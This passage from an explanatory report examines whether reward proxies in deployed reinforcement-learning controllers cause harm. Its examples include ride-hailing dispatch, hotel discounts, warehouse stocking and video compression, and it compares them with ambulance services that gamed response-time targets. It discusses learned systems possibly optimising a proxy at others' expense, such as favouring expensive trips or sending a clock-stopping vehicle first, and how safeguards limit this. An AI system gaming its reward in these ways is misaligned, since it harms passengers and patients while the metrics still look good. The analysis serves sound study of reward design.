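Income, the measure closest to the reward, rose most on average. If both methods received the same number of requests, income per completed trip rose by about 0.9%. The system may therefore have favoured more expensive trips, which would benefit drivers and the company but not passengers who wanted short rides.

City VI comes closest to the pattern expected from a mismatched reward, because income rose slightly while completed requests fell by over 1%. But City VI supplied less than 2% of the data, and the published results have no margins of error. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that simple matching already works well in small cities, where drivers and requests are sparse. Success on the proxy at the expense of something else cannot explain the results in City V, because all three measures fell there, including income.

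Lyft used a similar reward, drivers' earnings, and reported a wider range of outcomes. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes tests in 2021 in which the company repeatedly turned the learned system on and off. While it was on, 13% fewer requests failed to find a driver, riders cancelled 3% less often and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at over $30 million a year. Rewarding drivers' earnings thus also improved service for riders, probably because a driver in the right place can serve more of them.

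The more obvious reward, a short pick-up time, can work badly when drivers are scarce. The nearest driver may then be far away, and the long drive to the rider leaves fewer drivers free, which makes the next pick-up even longer. Azagirre and colleagues call this cycle a wild goose chase.

*An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching in Ride-Hailing* (2024) changes the reward with the time of day, using pick-up distance in quiet periods and fares at peak times. Its experiments use samples of supply and demand. The quiet-period reward is minus the total pick-up distance of the orders served. On its own, this would be highest if the platform served no orders, so the stated objective also includes the share of orders completed.

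### Hotels, warehouses and video

Rawat describes several deployments outside transport and energy. They differ in how closely the reward matches the outcome that the company measured.

| Use | Trained reward | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts at five Shanghai hotels, 2015 | Room payments, net of cancellations | Revenue per available room rose 11.8% |
| Stock ordering at Alibaba, 2025 | Weighted sum of days out of stock and time goods stay in stock | Goods spent one to two days less in stock, with no change in days out of stock |
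| Video compression for YouTube | Picture quality, with a limit on data use | Data use fell by an average of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic |

The hotel reward was nearly the same quantity as the measured outcome. The reward did not include the hotels' preferences among booking channels, such as direct bookings and travel agencies. A conventional program accounted for those preferences after the learned policy had recommended an average discount.

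Alibaba's reward treated one percentage point of days out of stock as equivalent to about two days of storage. Even if that ratio was wrong, the result was an improvement for any operator who wanted less of both, because storage time fell and days out of stock did not rise. Alibaba estimated the improvement by comparing the results with a simulation of its previous system.

The video system shows more clearly how the choice of metric can exaggerate a controller's benefit. Its training used a formula that compares pixels. In an offline test on 3,062 short clips, the best version needed 6.3% less data for the same quality as measured by that formula. By VMAF, a measure designed to predict viewers' ratings, the saving was 1.9%, about 70% smaller.

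### Why harmful cases may go unreported

Companies attribute the setbacks they report to causes other than the reward. An early version of Lyft's system recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases because it ignored some complications of the market. In a YouTube test, viewing time fell by about 0.5% when engineers relaxed a limit in the recommendation system's learning algorithm.

The two bus pilots, the two cooling trials and the five commercial systems make up seven programmes, which is too few to show that harm is rare. If one programme in ten did harm, there would still be a 48% chance that none of seven independent programmes did. That calculation also assumes that operators would notice any harm and publish it.

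Companies choose which projects to write about, and a controller that fails in a simulator or a short test seldom reaches live operation. Companies may also withhold details. DiDi reported a 5.3% improvement after full deployment in one city but did not name the metric. Rawat notes that the Alibaba paper omits details for confidentiality and that few field applications are adequately documented.

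Some harm would go undetected even in a careful test. If a rider deletes the app after a bad evening with a learned dispatch system, the company loses that rider's trips both when the system is on and when it is off, so comparing the two would not reveal the loss. Chiller wear that builds up over years would also be hard to detect in a three-month trial with alternating days.

Safeguards may also have prevented harm. Most of these controllers had few available actions. The hotel policy could choose an average discount of 10%, 20% or 30%, and the bus controller could only recommend a hold. Facebook's notification system subtracts a penalty for each notification, and a separate controller keeps the sending rate close to the previous system's. Without these restrictions, rewarding user activity could lead the system to send far too many notifications.

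Human approval adds another check if the harm is visible at the time, as when a supervisor sees a full bus waiting needlessly. Handing control back to older rules, as the cooling system did, protects against exceeding known limits. Neither helps much when each action looks reasonable and the harm falls on something nobody measures. These safeguards also make the trials less informative about rewards. Since only 18% of the trips in the Route 81 pilot left as advised, even a badly chosen reward might have had little effect on the service.

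### When people work to a target

Human-run services provide better-documented cases of a target defeating its purpose. In the early 2000s, England's ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) reports that recorded response times clustered just below eight minutes, and that inspectors found about a third of the services had "corrected" some times to bring them under the limit.

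Services could also meet the target by sending a car or motorcycle that stopped the clock but could not take the patient to hospital. The target did not include the patient's further wait for an ambulance. In 2017, NHS England changed the rule for most emergency calls so that, if a patient needs transport, the clock stops only when a vehicle that can provide it arrives.

Like the 60-second elevator measure, the ambulance target did not account for how far a response exceeded the time limit. Its clock could also stop before the patient had the help they needed. Using the same target as a dispatch algorithm's reward would also favor sending a motorcycle first.

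The case does not show that an algorithm would do so. Whether it would depends on the vehicles it could send and on whether training led it to that strategy. A controller that can only dispatch vehicles cannot alter records. People also respond to things outside the reward, such as fear for their jobs, professional pride and concern for the patient.

Chicago's transit agency told bus drivers that it would not enforce punctuality during the pilots, but many still kept close to the timetable. On a frequent route, this habit worked against the even spacing that shortens waits. Unlike these drivers, a controller retrained with a new reward would not keep pursuing the old target, but it would also lose any useful behavior that the new reward did not encourage.
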